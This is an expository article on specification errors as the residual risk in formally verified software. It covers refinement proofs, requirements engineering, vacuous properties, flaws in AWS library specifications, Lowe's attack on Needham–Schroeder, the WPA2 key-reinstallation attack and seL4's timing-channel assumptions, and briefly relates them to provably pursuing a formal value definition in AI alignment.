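# Specification error as the residual risk in formally verified systems

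## What a correctness proof establishes and what it assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as its formal specification requires. The proof covers every input, not only those somebody thought to test. Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1948, according to McCarthy (1989) in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, and Floyd generalized the method in 1967. Researchers have since verified operating-system kernels, compilers and distributed systems.

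A correctness proof shows that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification is right. A specification error is a mismatch between the specification and either what people intended or the facts about the world, and it can exist even when the proof is flawless. The residual risk is the chance of serious failure that remains after everyone has accepted the proof. Software engineers have faced this risk for decades. It also applies to a proposal in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. The proposal is to write a formal expression meant to capture what people value, called a value definition, and build a system that provably pursues it. The proof would not reveal errors in the value definition.

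### Specifications, programs and machine-checked proofs

A specification is a formal statement of what a system must do and of the assumptions about its surroundings under which the claim holds. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) makes the same division. The required property concerns the system's behaviour, for instance that a database always returns the latest value written to it. The environment assumptions concern everything the proof does not cover, for instance that the network may delay a message but never alters one.

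The implementation is the program that runs. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) illustrates the difference between a specification and a program with a milk delivery route. The specification is to make one delivery at each store while driving the shortest total distance. The program is the turn-by-turn route. Finding that route is much harder than stating the requirements, which is why a specification can be shorter than the program that satisfies it.

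A proof assistant is software in which a person builds a proof while the machine checks every step against the fixed rules of a logic. The checking matters because proofs about programs are long and tedious, and De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) attacked program verification for that reason. As Barwise summarises their argument in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, mathematicians come to trust a proof because colleagues read it and try to break it, and nobody would do that for a proof about a program. Machine checking greatly weakens this objection, but it does not answer the question from the logician J. Barkley Rosser at the head of their paper: if someone offers a precise definition to match a vague intuition, how do they intend to show that the two are the same?

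The result of a verification has a simple shape. Let E stand for the environment assumptions and Q for the required property. Then:

*for every behaviour b of the program, if E holds of b, then Q holds of b.*

A behaviour here is one complete run, including the inputs and whatever the surroundings do. The theorem covers every run that satisfies E, which no test suite can do, but it gives no information about runs where E fails. The theorem can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds for any program and so gives no information about the behaviour that anyone cares about. This happens if the assumptions contradict each other, because then no run satisfies E, or if Q is true of every possible run.

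### How refinement links a description to code

Because a short required property is much more abstract than several thousand lines of C, people usually connect the two in stages. A refinement proof shows that a detailed description of a system allows no behavior that a more abstract description of the same system forbids.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, explain the method for a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls the hardware on behalf of all the others. Among other things, a kernel decides which waiting task runs next. The abstract level requires only that the scheduler pick some task that is ready to run, or else the idle task, which does nothing. The middle level specifies an algorithm that searches the queues in order of priority and takes the first ready task. The lowest level is C code with pointers and arrays. Klein and colleagues prove that the C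 code refines the middle level and that the middle level refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract level.

Each of these proofs works by forward simulation. The prover defines a relation R that pairs states of the detailed system with states of the abstract one. Suppose R pairs the detailed state s with the abstract state σ, and the detailed system can step from s to s′. The prover must show that the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ that R pairs with s′. If this holds for every step from every paired state, it holds for runs of any length by induction. R must also require the externally visible parts of paired states to be equal, so every visible behaviour of the code is one that the abstract description permits.

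Refinement carries a specification's gaps down to the lower levels along with its guarantees. In the seL4 proof, for example, the abstract scheduling rule always permits the idle task, so a scheduler that chose only that task would satisfy the rule, and the computer would never do any work. The middle level of the proof excludes such a scheduler, but a reader who looked only at the abstract level, which is the one meant for reading, would not see this.

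### Zave and Jackson: from the machine to the world

People usually want a program for its effects in the world, such as aircraft landing or patients recovering, rather than for its outputs. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that studies the step from outputs to these effects. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave it a standard framework in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". They start from the premise, which Jackson also sets out in *The meaning of requirements*, that requirements directly concern the part of the world where people will install the machine and judge its effects, rather than the machine itself.

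The framework has three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines for its students. A requirement is a property that the customer would like the environment to have because of the machine. Domain knowledge is a property that the environment has anyway, with or without the machine. A specification, in Zave and Jackson's narrower use of the word, is a wished-for property that developers can implement directly. The three must fit together as follows:

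*domain knowledge, specification ⊢ requirement*

The turnstile (⊢) means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) calls this relation the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula. In the terms used above, Zave and Jackson's specification is the required property of the program, and their domain knowledge is a set of environment assumptions that covers people and machinery as well as the disk and the network.

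McCarthy, apparently independently, drew much the same distinction in 1989 with the example of a program that controls landings at an airport. The program receives requests to land, detects whether an aircraft has cleared the runway, and gives instructions to pilots. It must clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has landed and left the runway. Whether the code does this is a purely mathematical question. But the goal is for the aircraft to land safely, which depends on working sensors and radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft, and the absence of any aircraft that is not using the system. McCarthy argued that whether the program achieves this goal can also become a mathematical question if someone supplies a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft. One could then prove that the aircraft will land safely if the program gives the right instructions.

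So a careful team could have two proofs, one showing that the code issues the specified instructions and another showing that those instructions lead to safe landings if pilots obey them. Neither would establish that pilots obey or that the team wrote down the right goal. If an aircraft's radio is dead, the domain knowledge is false, and a collision can follow even though both proofs are valid. And if the team formalises "land safely" as "no landing ends in a collision", a program that never clears anyone to land satisfies the specification.

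More proof cannot close this last gap, because formal symbols ultimately depend on informal descriptions for their meaning. A formula might contain the symbol *runway_clear*. Zave and Jackson call the informal description that ties such a symbol to the actual runway a designation. Some symbols can be defined through others, but those definitions eventually rely on symbols that only ordinary language connects to the world. Checking that connection is validation, the task of finding out whether a specification is the right one, whereas verification takes the specification as given and checks the system against it.

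### A worked example: the sorting routine

Sorting is about the simplest task on which all this can go wrong. A programmer wants a function *sort* that takes a list of whole numbers and returns it in ascending order. She writes the required property as:

*for every list L, the list sort(L) is ordered,*

where a list is ordered if no item is larger than any item after it. This looks right. Now consider a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. The proof takes two steps. For any L, *sort*(L) is the empty list, by the definition of the program. The empty list is ordered, because it has no items and so no item larger than a later one. A proof assistant accepts this at once, for every input, and the acceptance is correct. A program that always returned the list [1, 2, 3] would pass as well.

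The missing clause is that sorting must keep the items:

*for every list L and every number x, x occurs in sort(L) exactly as many times as it occurs in L.*

The proof for the empty-list program now breaks down. It would require that every number occur zero times in every list, and the list [3] refutes that. The exact wording of the clause matters too. If it asked only for the same items, without the number of times, a program that silently deleted duplicates would get through. Here is how four programs fare on the input [3, 1, 3]:

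| Program | Output | Ordered | Same items | Same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | [ ] | yes | no | no |
| Sorts and deletes duplicates | [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| Returns the input unchanged | [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |
| Sorts | [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes |

For whole numbers, the two clauses together allow exactly one acceptable output for each input. Two ordered lists that contain the same numbers equally often must begin with the same smallest number. Removing that number from both lists leaves two shorter lists to which the same argument applies, and this repeats until nothing is left. Few specifications of real systems determine the result completely.

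Even so, the clauses of the sorting specification constrain only the result, so a program that took a century to sort a thousand numbers would satisfy them. They also allow job applications with equal scores to come out in either order, although the office may have intended the earlier one to come first.

Smith has a similar example with factoring. The specification asks for two numbers A and B whose product is C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, with a valid proof. If the specification is changed to forbid the number 1, the program may return −1 and −14. A single trial run exposes the mistake in toy cases like these, and nobody writing a sorting routine would return the empty list anyway. But the weak property doesn't require the sorted list to keep the original items, so that depends on the programmer's good sense, and the proof can still go through if a later edit starts to lose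 items.

### Where a fault can survive

A correct proof rules out implementation errors, the places where the program departs from its specification. Faults can still survive in the specification, the proof tools, the unproved code and the hardware. These make up the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to show that the system behaves as intended. The sorting routine can illustrate all four kinds of fault.

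- The required property may be wrong or incomplete, as when it leaves out the clause about keeping the items.
- An environment assumption may be false. The proof may take for granted that no other program changes the list during sorting, or that the memory chip returns what the processor stored in it.
- The proof tools may be faulty, so that the assistant accepts an invalid step, or the compiler turns a proved program into machine code that does something else.
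- The unproved code may be faulty. Something has to read the numbers from a file and hand them to the routine, and if this interface code drops the last line, the routine will perfectly sort the wrong list.

The boundaries between types of fault are not sharp. When interface code drops a line, one can blame either the code or the assumption that the routine receives the whole file, so anyone who counts faults by type has to choose.

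Newcomers tend to worry most about the proof tools, but people who work with these tools worry about them less. McCarthy thought a bug in a proof checker was unlikely to make it wrongly confirm its own correctness. Klein and colleagues note that the part of their proof assistant that checks proofs is small, and that an independent checker would take only a few hundred lines. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, which lists the project's assumptions, advises readers who are worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead.

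### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

The first sustained arguments about these limits came from philosophers and philosophically minded computer scientists in the 1980s. Smith, who was both a philosopher and a computer scientist, opened his paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American missile-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet attack because its radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon. The officers who conferred about the alarm doubted it, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody fired.

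Smith thought a proof would not have helped, because designers base both the program and the specification on the same model of the world, and a proof only checks one against the other. If the model omits the moon, so does the specification, and the proof still succeeds. Logic has a developed theory of how programs relate to models but, Smith argued, no theory of how models relate to the world. He therefore proposed the name "relative consistency" for what a proof shows and called the word "correctness" "somewhere between misleading and immoral". He also did not think that more care would solve the problem. A buyer who tries to specify a refrigerator can list temperature, volume and power, and will still forget to exclude one that flings objects out when the door opens.

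The argument establishes that a gap always exists, but not how often that gap contains something dangerous. Smith's own example involved an unverified system.

James Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, made the different and more sweeping claim that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes comes from experience and is never certain. Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised certainty about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had promised such certainty.

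Hoare wrote that one can work out by pure deduction all the consequences of executing a program "in any given environment". Barwise's article on the dispute quoted the sentence without those four words, as the mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out in a letter to him. The omitted words make Hoare's claim conditional. Barwise replied that the phrase was itself ambiguous, since "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them, and deduction applies only to the model.

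Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can verify a real program. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, the proof takes one step, so verification is possible. However, this refutation relies on a specification that places no requirements on the program.

Much of the dispute was about terminology. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, which is also how McCarthy and Barwise defended it. In Barwise's version, the most useful one, a theorem about a bridge or an orbit applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits, and engineers have good reason to rely on such theorems. Models of computers fit unusually well because people built the machines and understand them, so Fetzer's worry seems minor on this point.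 But Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of the whole system, which includes its users and surroundings. On the whole system he agreed with Smith, writing that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a user's beliefs and wishes. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later used nearly the same phrase as Smith, writing in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

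None of them concluded that proofs are worthless, and Smith called a proof "added insurance" and observed that trying to construct one often brings muddles in the model to light. A conditional guarantee is useful because it reduces how much people have to check. Klein and colleagues point out that, with their proof, a reviewer can set aside 7,500 lines of C and examine only the specification and the assumptions. This helps when the specification and assumptions are easier to judge than the code. Fonseca and colleagues give the usual reason to expect this, which is that a specification is often smaller and simpler than the program, and people can inspect it by hand. The benefit shrinks as the specification grows, and it is smallest where nobody can read all of it or try it out.

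## The kinds of specification error

Three things help sort the ways a correctness theorem can mislead people: the environment assumptions E, the required property Q, and the requirement R that someone had in mind when writing Q. Nobody has a formal statement of R, or they would have used it as Q, but people can still judge whether a particular run satisfies R.

| Kind of error | Definition |
|---|---|
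| Property too weak | Some run satisfies Q but not R. |
| Property plainly wrong | Some run satisfies R but not Q. |
| Vacuous property | One could put an absurd demand in place of the real one, and the theorem would still hold. |
| False environment assumption | Some run that happens in practice does not satisfy E. |
| Missing property | Q and R agree on every run, but people also wanted something that nobody wrote down. |

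One specification can contain several of these errors, and in real cases one error often hides another.

### Weak and wrong properties

The sorting property is too weak because it doesn't require the output to keep the input's items. A similar mistake survived for at least two years in a C library of basic data structures that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had verified. The engineers used a bounded model checker, which examines every run up to some size limit instead of proving a theorem for all sizes. They also wrote the specifications in C, as 169 checks that cover more than 20,000 lines. Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year repeating these checks with other tools. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports that they found errors in the specifications but no new bugs in the library.

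One of these concerned the byte buffer, a structure that records a memory address, the number of bytes the buffer can hold (its capacity) and the number in use (its length). A valid buffer must have as much writable memory as its capacity, but the specification required only as much as its length. An empty buffer with a capacity of ten bytes and no memory behind it therefore counted as valid, and a program that relied on the capacity could write to an address that does not exist. Every genuine buffer also satisfies the weaker condition, because its length never exceeds its capacity. Priya and colleagues explain that this is why unit tests had not caught the mistake. Weak properties are generally hard to notice because correct programs satisfy them too.

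A plainly wrong property should be easier to catch, since a correct program can violate it, and the proof then fails. It goes unnoticed if the check excludes the cases that would expose it. The same library has a function that multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the product is too large for the machine to store. The specification should have required that the product be too large whenever the function reports an error, but it tested whether the *sum* was too large. If the machine could store numbers up to 255, for example, 16 × 16 = 256 would be too large but 16 + 16 = 32 would not, so a correct function would violate the property.

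The engineers missed this error because, to save computing time, they had let the first number be only zero or the largest possible value. Zero times anything is never too large. The largest value times 2 or more is always too large, and so is the corresponding sum. The wrong property happens to be true for these inputs. Priya and colleagues had a faster tool, so they removed the restriction and found a counterexample.

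Another plainly wrong specification treated an empty string and an empty buffer as different when comparing their contents. The error surfaced only after Priya's team changed the model of memory allocation so that requests could fail. The original checks had never reached the code paths where the comparison went wrong.

### Vacuous properties

In a model where no request ever arrives, the property "every request gets an answer within five steps" holds, because an implication is true when its condition is false. "Every request destroys the machine within five steps" holds for the same reason. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi use this kind of substitution as the general test for vacuity, looking for properties that hold in a model and would still hold if they were made stronger.

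The AWS library had a check of this sort in its priority queue, a structure that keeps items in order of urgency. In simplified form, the check was meant to run if a number *a* was either less than *b* − 5 or at least *b* + 5, but somebody had written "and" instead of "or". No number can meet both conditions, so the check never ran, and it would have passed whatever the queue did. A coverage report, which lists the lines a check has executed, showed that this line had not run, but it seems nobody noticed for at least two years.

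Repairing the multiplication check may have created another vacuous check. AWS replaced the mistaken test of the sum with the model checker's built-in test for products that are too large. But when engineers prepare the library for this model checker, the same built-in test also replaces the multiplication function, so, as Priya and colleagues point out, the repaired check examines no code that the library executes.

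Contradictory assumptions make a theorem vacuous more drastically, because any statement can be derived from a contradiction. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) gives a small example in Coq, the proof assistant used to verify the C compiler CompCert. Suppose a developer wants to assume that there is a natural number called *size* that is less than 10, but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is less than 0, so the assumption contradicts arithmetic. Coq would then accept both a proof that the compiler is correct and a proof that it is not.

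The remedy is to prove that something satisfies the assumption. For "*size* is less than 10", the number 0 satisfies it. The proof gets harder as the list of assumptions grows because, as Monniaux and Boulmé warn, individually harmless assumptions can contradict each other.

The best-known figure for how often properties pass vacuously comes from hardware. Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 1997 that typically about 20 per cent of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure summarises one group's experience of first runs, before anyone has cleaned up the properties, so it doesn't measure the share of vacuous properties in a finished verification.

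Later work also casts doubt on the claim that properties that pass vacuously "always" signal a problem. Purandare and Somenzi write that they "often" do. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites studies in which the people doing the verification did not consider every vacuity a problem. For example, a property about error handling may pass vacuously in a model of a component that cannot produce the error. The share of properties with a harmful fault was therefore probably below 20 per cent, though how far below is unknown. Even so, if about one in five properties passes for a trivial reason on a first run, a pass on that run is weak evidence.

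### False environment assumptions

A verified program can violate the required property because of a false assumption, even when the proof is valid and the property is stated correctly. Monniaux and Boulmé give a short example. Coq treats every function as a mathematical function, which always returns the same result for the same input. If a program calls a function *f* twice with the same input and reports whether the results are equal, Coq proves that the answer is always "true". But if a programmer connects *f* to outside code that keeps a counter and returns the next number at each call, the program answers "false".

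This can happen in many ways during ordinary verification work. To keep checks manageable, engineers often replace a function that the code calls with a short stand-in that describes what the function does. AWS used one for deleting an entry from a hash table, a structure for looking things up quickly. The stand-in did not reduce the table's count of its entries, although the real function does. When Priya and colleagues put the real function back, they found that the count could become negative, because a second assumption, about the table's starting state, allowed more entries than the count recorded. The faulty stand-in had hidden this problem.

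#### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

An instructive case of a false assumption involves a protocol that Needham and Schroeder (1978) proposed in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*. The protocol uses public-key encryption to let two parties on a network confirm each other's identity. Each participant has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only that participant can read, and a matching secret key. The participant can also sign a message with the secret key, and others can check the signature with the public key. The protocol relies on nonces, random numbers that a participant generates for a single run.

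Suppose Alice wants to talk to Bob with the help of a server that knows everyone's public key. Na is Alice's nonce and Nb is Bob's. The last column shows what Burrows, Abadi and Needham derived from each message in *A Logic of Authentication* (1989).

| Message | From and to | Content | What follows in the 1989 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to server | Alice, Bob | Nothing |
| 2 | Server to Alice | Bob's public key and name, signed | Alice believes that this is Bob's key |
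| 3 | Alice to Bob | Na, Alice, encrypted for Bob | Bob has Na but cannot tell who sent it |
| 4 | Bob to server | Bob, Alice | Nothing |
| 5 | Server to Bob | Alice's public key and name, signed | Bob believes that this is Alice's key |
| 6 | Bob to Alice | Na, Nb, encrypted for Alice | Alice believes that Bob believes Nb is a secret between the two of them |
| 7 | Alice to Bob | Nb, encrypted for Bob | Bob believes that Alice believes Na is a secret between the two of them |

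The idea behind messages 3, 6 and 7 is that only Bob could have opened message 3, so whoever returns Na must be Bob, and only Alice could have opened message 6, so whoever returns Nb must be Alice.

The logic of Burrows and colleagues makes this reasoning explicit. Its formulas state what a participant believes, sees or has once said, and whether a message is fresh, meaning nobody sent it before the current run. Under one rule, if Alice believes a number is a secret between her and Bob, and she sees a statement combined with that number, she may believe that Bob once made the statement. Under another, if the statement is also fresh, she may believe that Bob still holds it to be true. Message 6 combines Nb with Na, which is a fresh secret, so these rules give the conclusion in the table.

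The rules can be applied only after the starting assumptions are listed, and this protocol has fifteen. The last two, which surprised Burrows and colleagues, are that Alice and Bob each assume the server's message with the other's key is fresh. Nothing in the message shows this, so an attacker could replay an old message containing a key that is no longer safe. The analysis exposed this weakness, and Burrows and colleagues proposed adding timestamps to fix it.

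The logic itself assumes that participants are honest, in that they believe whatever they say, and this assumption is not among the fifteen. Burrows and colleagues acknowledged in their introduction that they allowed for hostile intruders but did not try to deal with "the authentication of an untrustworthy principal" (a principal is a participant).

#### Lowe's attack

*An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995) shows what happens if one legitimate user, Mallory, is dishonest. She can intercept and insert messages, which Needham and Schroeder had allowed for, but she also has her own public key, and Alice starts an ordinary conversation with her. Lowe assumes that everyone already has the right public keys, so only messages 3, 6 and 7 matter. Mallory runs the protocol with Alice under her own name and, at the same time, with Bob under Alice's name.

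| Step | From and to | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Mallory | Na, Alice, encrypted for Mallory |
| 2 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | Na, Alice, encrypted for Bob |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Mallory intercepts it | Na, Nb, encrypted for Alice |
| 4 | Mallory to Alice | The same message, which Mallory cannot open |
| 5 | Alice to Mallory | Nb, encrypted for Mallory |
| 6 | Mallory, posing as Alice, to Bob | Nb, encrypted for Bob |

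Alice follows the protocol correctly. In step 4 she receives her own nonce together with a new one, which is what she expects from Mallory, so she returns the new one. Mallory has in effect used Alice to decrypt Bob's message, without breaking the encryption. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice, and Mallory knows both nonces. If Bob is a bank that accepts the nonces as proof of identity, Mallory can tell him to move £1,000 from Alice's account to her own.

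The 1989 derivation stops applying at the seventh message, which consists only of the encrypted number Nb. Burrows and colleagues translated this message into a statement by Alice that Na is a secret between her and Bob, and that Bob believes the same of Nb. They justified the additions by arguing that Alice would not send the message unless she believed these things. In Lowe's attack, however, she sends Nb while believing that she shares both numbers with Mallory. The starting assumption that Nb is a secret between Alice and Bob is also false, because Mallory learns Nb in step 5.

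The repair is to add Bob's name to message 6. Alice then finds the name "Bob" in a message that she expected from Mallory and stops. In 1995 Lowe could only conjecture that the new version was safe, but he gave better grounds for this in a second paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*. He stated the required property as a rule about the order of events, under which Bob may commit to a session with Alice only if she has started a run with him. He also described an intruder who could take part in normal runs as a user. A model checker then searched every run of a small system with one initiator and one responder. It confirmed that Alice could be sure of Bob, but found a run of eight events after which Bob could commit to a session that Alice had never started.

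With the name added, the search found no attack, and Lowe proved by hand that an attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small system he had searched. His result still depends on assumptions, such as that nobody can guess a nonce, but it no longer requires all users to be honest.

The Needham-Schroeder protocol had been public for 17 years when Lowe broke it. Needham and Schroeder assumed an intruder on every communication path and called this the only safe view. But they also assumed that participants "worked in the way they were supposed to work", as Roger Needham (1999) recalled in *Keynote Address*, a talk about how the environment of security protocols had changed. That assumption may be fair for colleagues on one organisation's network, but it is a poor one for strangers on the internet. An assumption about the environment can therefore become false even if nobody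 changes the specification or the proof.

### A missing property in Wi-Fi security

In the Needham–Schroeder case, the analysis at least had the right goal. A proof can also establish a correct and important property while users depend on another that nobody has stated, as happened with WPA2, a standard for protecting Wi-Fi networks.

A device and an access point that use WPA2 begin with a four-message handshake. Both already know a master key, which on a home network comes from the password. They exchange nonces in the first two messages, and each side uses the nonces and the master key to compute the same new session key. In the third message the access point confirms that it has the session key. The device then installs the key, meaning it starts using it to encrypt data, and sends the fourth message. For each packet, the device combines the session key with a packet number that goes up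 by one each time. The key and number together determine the keystream, a string of bits that hides the packet's contents.

In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the WPA2 four-way handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side is talking to the party it thinks it is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on the handshake. An attacker can block the fourth message, which makes the access point resend the third. A vulnerable device then reinstalls the same key and resets the packet number to its starting value, so it encrypts new packets with keystreams it has already used.

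The harm follows from simple algebra. Let K be a keystream, let P₁ and P₂ be two packets, and let ⊕ be the operation that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The device sends

*C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K.*

The attacker combines the two encrypted packets. Any string combined with itself gives only zeros, so K cancels out:

*C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂.*

Much network traffic is predictable, so the attacker often knows or can guess P₁ and can then work out P₂ immediately.

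The attacker never learns the session key, and the device and the access point are both genuine, so everything in the 2005 theorem remains true. Vanhoef and Piessens pointed this out themselves. The proof concerned how the two sides agree on a key, and its model did not include the moment at which a device installs it. The missing property was something like this:

*no device encrypts two different packets with the same key and the same packet number.*

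Users care about the key's secrecy only because it helps keep their traffic private. Here the key stayed secret, but the traffic did not stay private. The formula for "the key is secret" was correct, so more care with it would not have helped. Someone had to notice that privacy also depends on what the device does with the key afterwards. The repair was only to forbid a device from resetting the packet number for a key it is already using.

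### Faults in proof tools

All these errors could occur even with a perfect proof tool, but proof tools have faults too. Monniaux and Boulmé quote a figure of about one critical bug found in Coq each year. One such bug affected data types with more than 255 cases and let users prove a false statement. Coq's developers keep a public list of these bugs, with an estimate of whether a user could trigger each one by accident. Monniaux and Boulmé think it highly unlikely that compiler developers would accidentally trigger a bug that produced a false proof, looked innocent in the source code and escaped testing. They did not measure this likelihood, but their judgement is plausible because several unlikely things would have to happen together.

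A proof tool can prove a false statement without being broken. With the mistyped assumption about *size*, Coq works correctly and still proves falsehoods, because it started from a contradiction. Neither fixing the proof checker nor running a second, independent one would help. The same is true of errors in the description of a programming language. Monniaux and Boulmé report that, without any bug in Coq, CompCert once gave an array three bytes where the C standard requires four, because it misapplied the rule for deciding which of two variables with the same name a line refers to.

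### Narrow and broad counts

The number of specification errors that studies of verified software report depends on how they define the term. A narrow definition includes only errors in the required property, which may be too weak, plainly wrong, vacuous or incomplete. A broader definition also includes false or contradictory assumptions about the environment. Neither definition includes faults in proof tools.

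Priya and colleagues list seven defects. Four are errors in what the checks required: the byte buffer, the comparison of empty strings, the multiplication and the priority queue. Two are errors in assumptions: the stand-in for deletion and a check that assumed the wrong kind of input string. The seventh is in the code of a library function, which the original model checker had replaced with its own version and so never examined. The narrow count of specification errors is therefore four out of seven, and the broad count, which includes errors in assumptions, is six out of seven. The byte buffer could be classified either way, because the checks used the description of a valid buffer both as an assumption about inputs and as a requirement on results.

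The Needham–Schroeder protocol is a case of specification error only on the broad count. Lowe called the 1989 analysis an "incorrect proof". On the narrow count this is harsh, since Burrows and colleagues had explicitly excluded dishonest participants, and an attack by a dishonest participant does not refute a theorem about honest ones. On the broad count Lowe has a point, because anyone who used the protocol on the strength of the analysis was relying on a false assumption. The WPA2 case belongs in both counts, since the required property as a whole left out something that people wanted.

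The choice of count affects what people are likely to conclude, though not how many systems fail. A careful reading of the required property is not enough to make a verified system safe, but people may infer that it is if a study finds few specification errors on the narrow count. Careful readers of the 1989 analysis could have agreed with every formula in it and still lost money to Mallory. To find errors in assumptions, people have to compare the specification with networks, hardware and users, and repeat the comparison when those change. The narrow count is useful for judging how well people express what they want. The broad count is the right one for residual risk, because an accepted proof leaves both kinds of error in place and either can harm whoever relies on the system.

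The broad count of specification errors needs a limit. One can describe any fault in unproved code as a false assumption, as with the interface code that dropped a line, so the count would include almost everything except faults in proof tools. A workable rule is to ask whether a competent team would correct the code or the assumption. Suppose a proof assumes that the disk driver saves data in the order it receives it, but a bug in the driver sometimes swaps two items. The team would fix the driver and keep the assumption, so the fault is in the code. If disks of that type normally reorder data, the team would have to change the assumption, so the fault is a specification error. By the same rule, the assumption that all users are honest was a specification error once the protocol was in use on open networks, since no engineer could have made it true.

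## The record of formally verified software

Few people re-examine a system after it has been proved correct, so there is little evidence on how often specification errors occur. The most detailed evidence comes from the seL4 kernel, the C compiler CompCert and three distributed systems. Amazon's C library and a particle accelerator's safety system are smaller cases.

### The seL4 kernel

seL4 is a microkernel, which means it contains only the mechanisms that need full control of the hardware. Nearly everything else, including the software that drives devices, runs as ordinary programs. In 2009 Klein and colleagues finished proving that its C code refines an abstract specification, by way of a middle level that they call the executable specification.

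| Level | Length | Work on the proof linking it to the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | 8 person-years, 110,000 lines of proof |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 3 person-years, 55,000 lines of proof |

The abstract specification is 4,900 lines of formal logic, more than half as long as the code, so reviewing it instead of the code saves only some of the work.

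During the first proof, which linked the abstract and executable specifications, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design. For example, some operations did not check user input, and others had side effects that temporarily broke a rule the rest of the kernel relied on. The other changes only made the proof easier.

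When a refinement proof gets stuck, the two specifications differ and people have to work out which one is wrong. For example, if the abstract specification requires the kernel to reject a certain invalid request and the executable specification has no such check, the proof fails at that request and the team adds the check. If neither specification has the check, they match and the proof may well succeed. The roughly 250 corrections are therefore good evidence that early specifications contain many mistakes and that proof work removes a lot of them, but they don't show how many mistakes the two specifications shared.

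The second proof exposed 160 implementation errors in the C code, 16 of which were also found by testing, early use and automatic code analysis. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places that a programmer had forgotten to update, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, since the kernel was new and few people had used it yet.

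#### Security theorems about the specification

The specification is 4,900 lines of logic, so a reader can't easily tell from it whether the kernel is secure. The team therefore proved shorter statements about it, which *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) brings together. The integrity theorem states that a program cannot change data without authorisation, and the confidentiality theorem states that a program cannot learn another program's information without authorisation. Because the C code refines the specification, both theorems also hold for the code. For the versions it covers, a separate proof shows that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

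Klein and colleagues argue that theorems like these narrow the gap between the formal specification and the requirements as people understand them. They have a good case, because the integrity proof would have failed if the abstract specification had let one program overwrite another's memory without permission.

seL4's integrity theorem holds only if whoever configures the system has not given isolated programs write access to each other. Its confidentiality theorem applies between large divisions called domains, but not between every pair of tasks. The seL4 project also acknowledges that users may expect the kernel to have properties that its theorems do not cover.

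#### Timing channels

The seL4 project lists several assumptions behind its proofs. They include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of boot code, and the correct management of caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Another assumption concerns devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could use such a device to overwrite the kernel, so the guarantee also depends on verifying those drivers.

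The confidentiality theorem assumes that the formal model of the hardware includes every channel through which information can pass. The project knows this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. Suppose program T has a secret bit and is written to leak it to program S, which has no permission to receive it. S first fills a cache with its own data. If the bit is 1, T then reads a lot of its own memory, which pushes S's data out of the cache. If the bit is 0, T does nothing. When S runs again, it times a read of its own data, which is slow if the bit is 1 and fast if it is 0. Neither program has accessed the other's memory, and the theorem still holds for the model.

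Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes the work on closing this gap as of 2026. For each part of the hardware that keeps a trace of what a program did, the kernel must be able either to give each program its own share or to reset that part when it switches programs. After a reset, the kernel must also wait until a fixed time before starting the next program, because the length of the switch could itself leak information.

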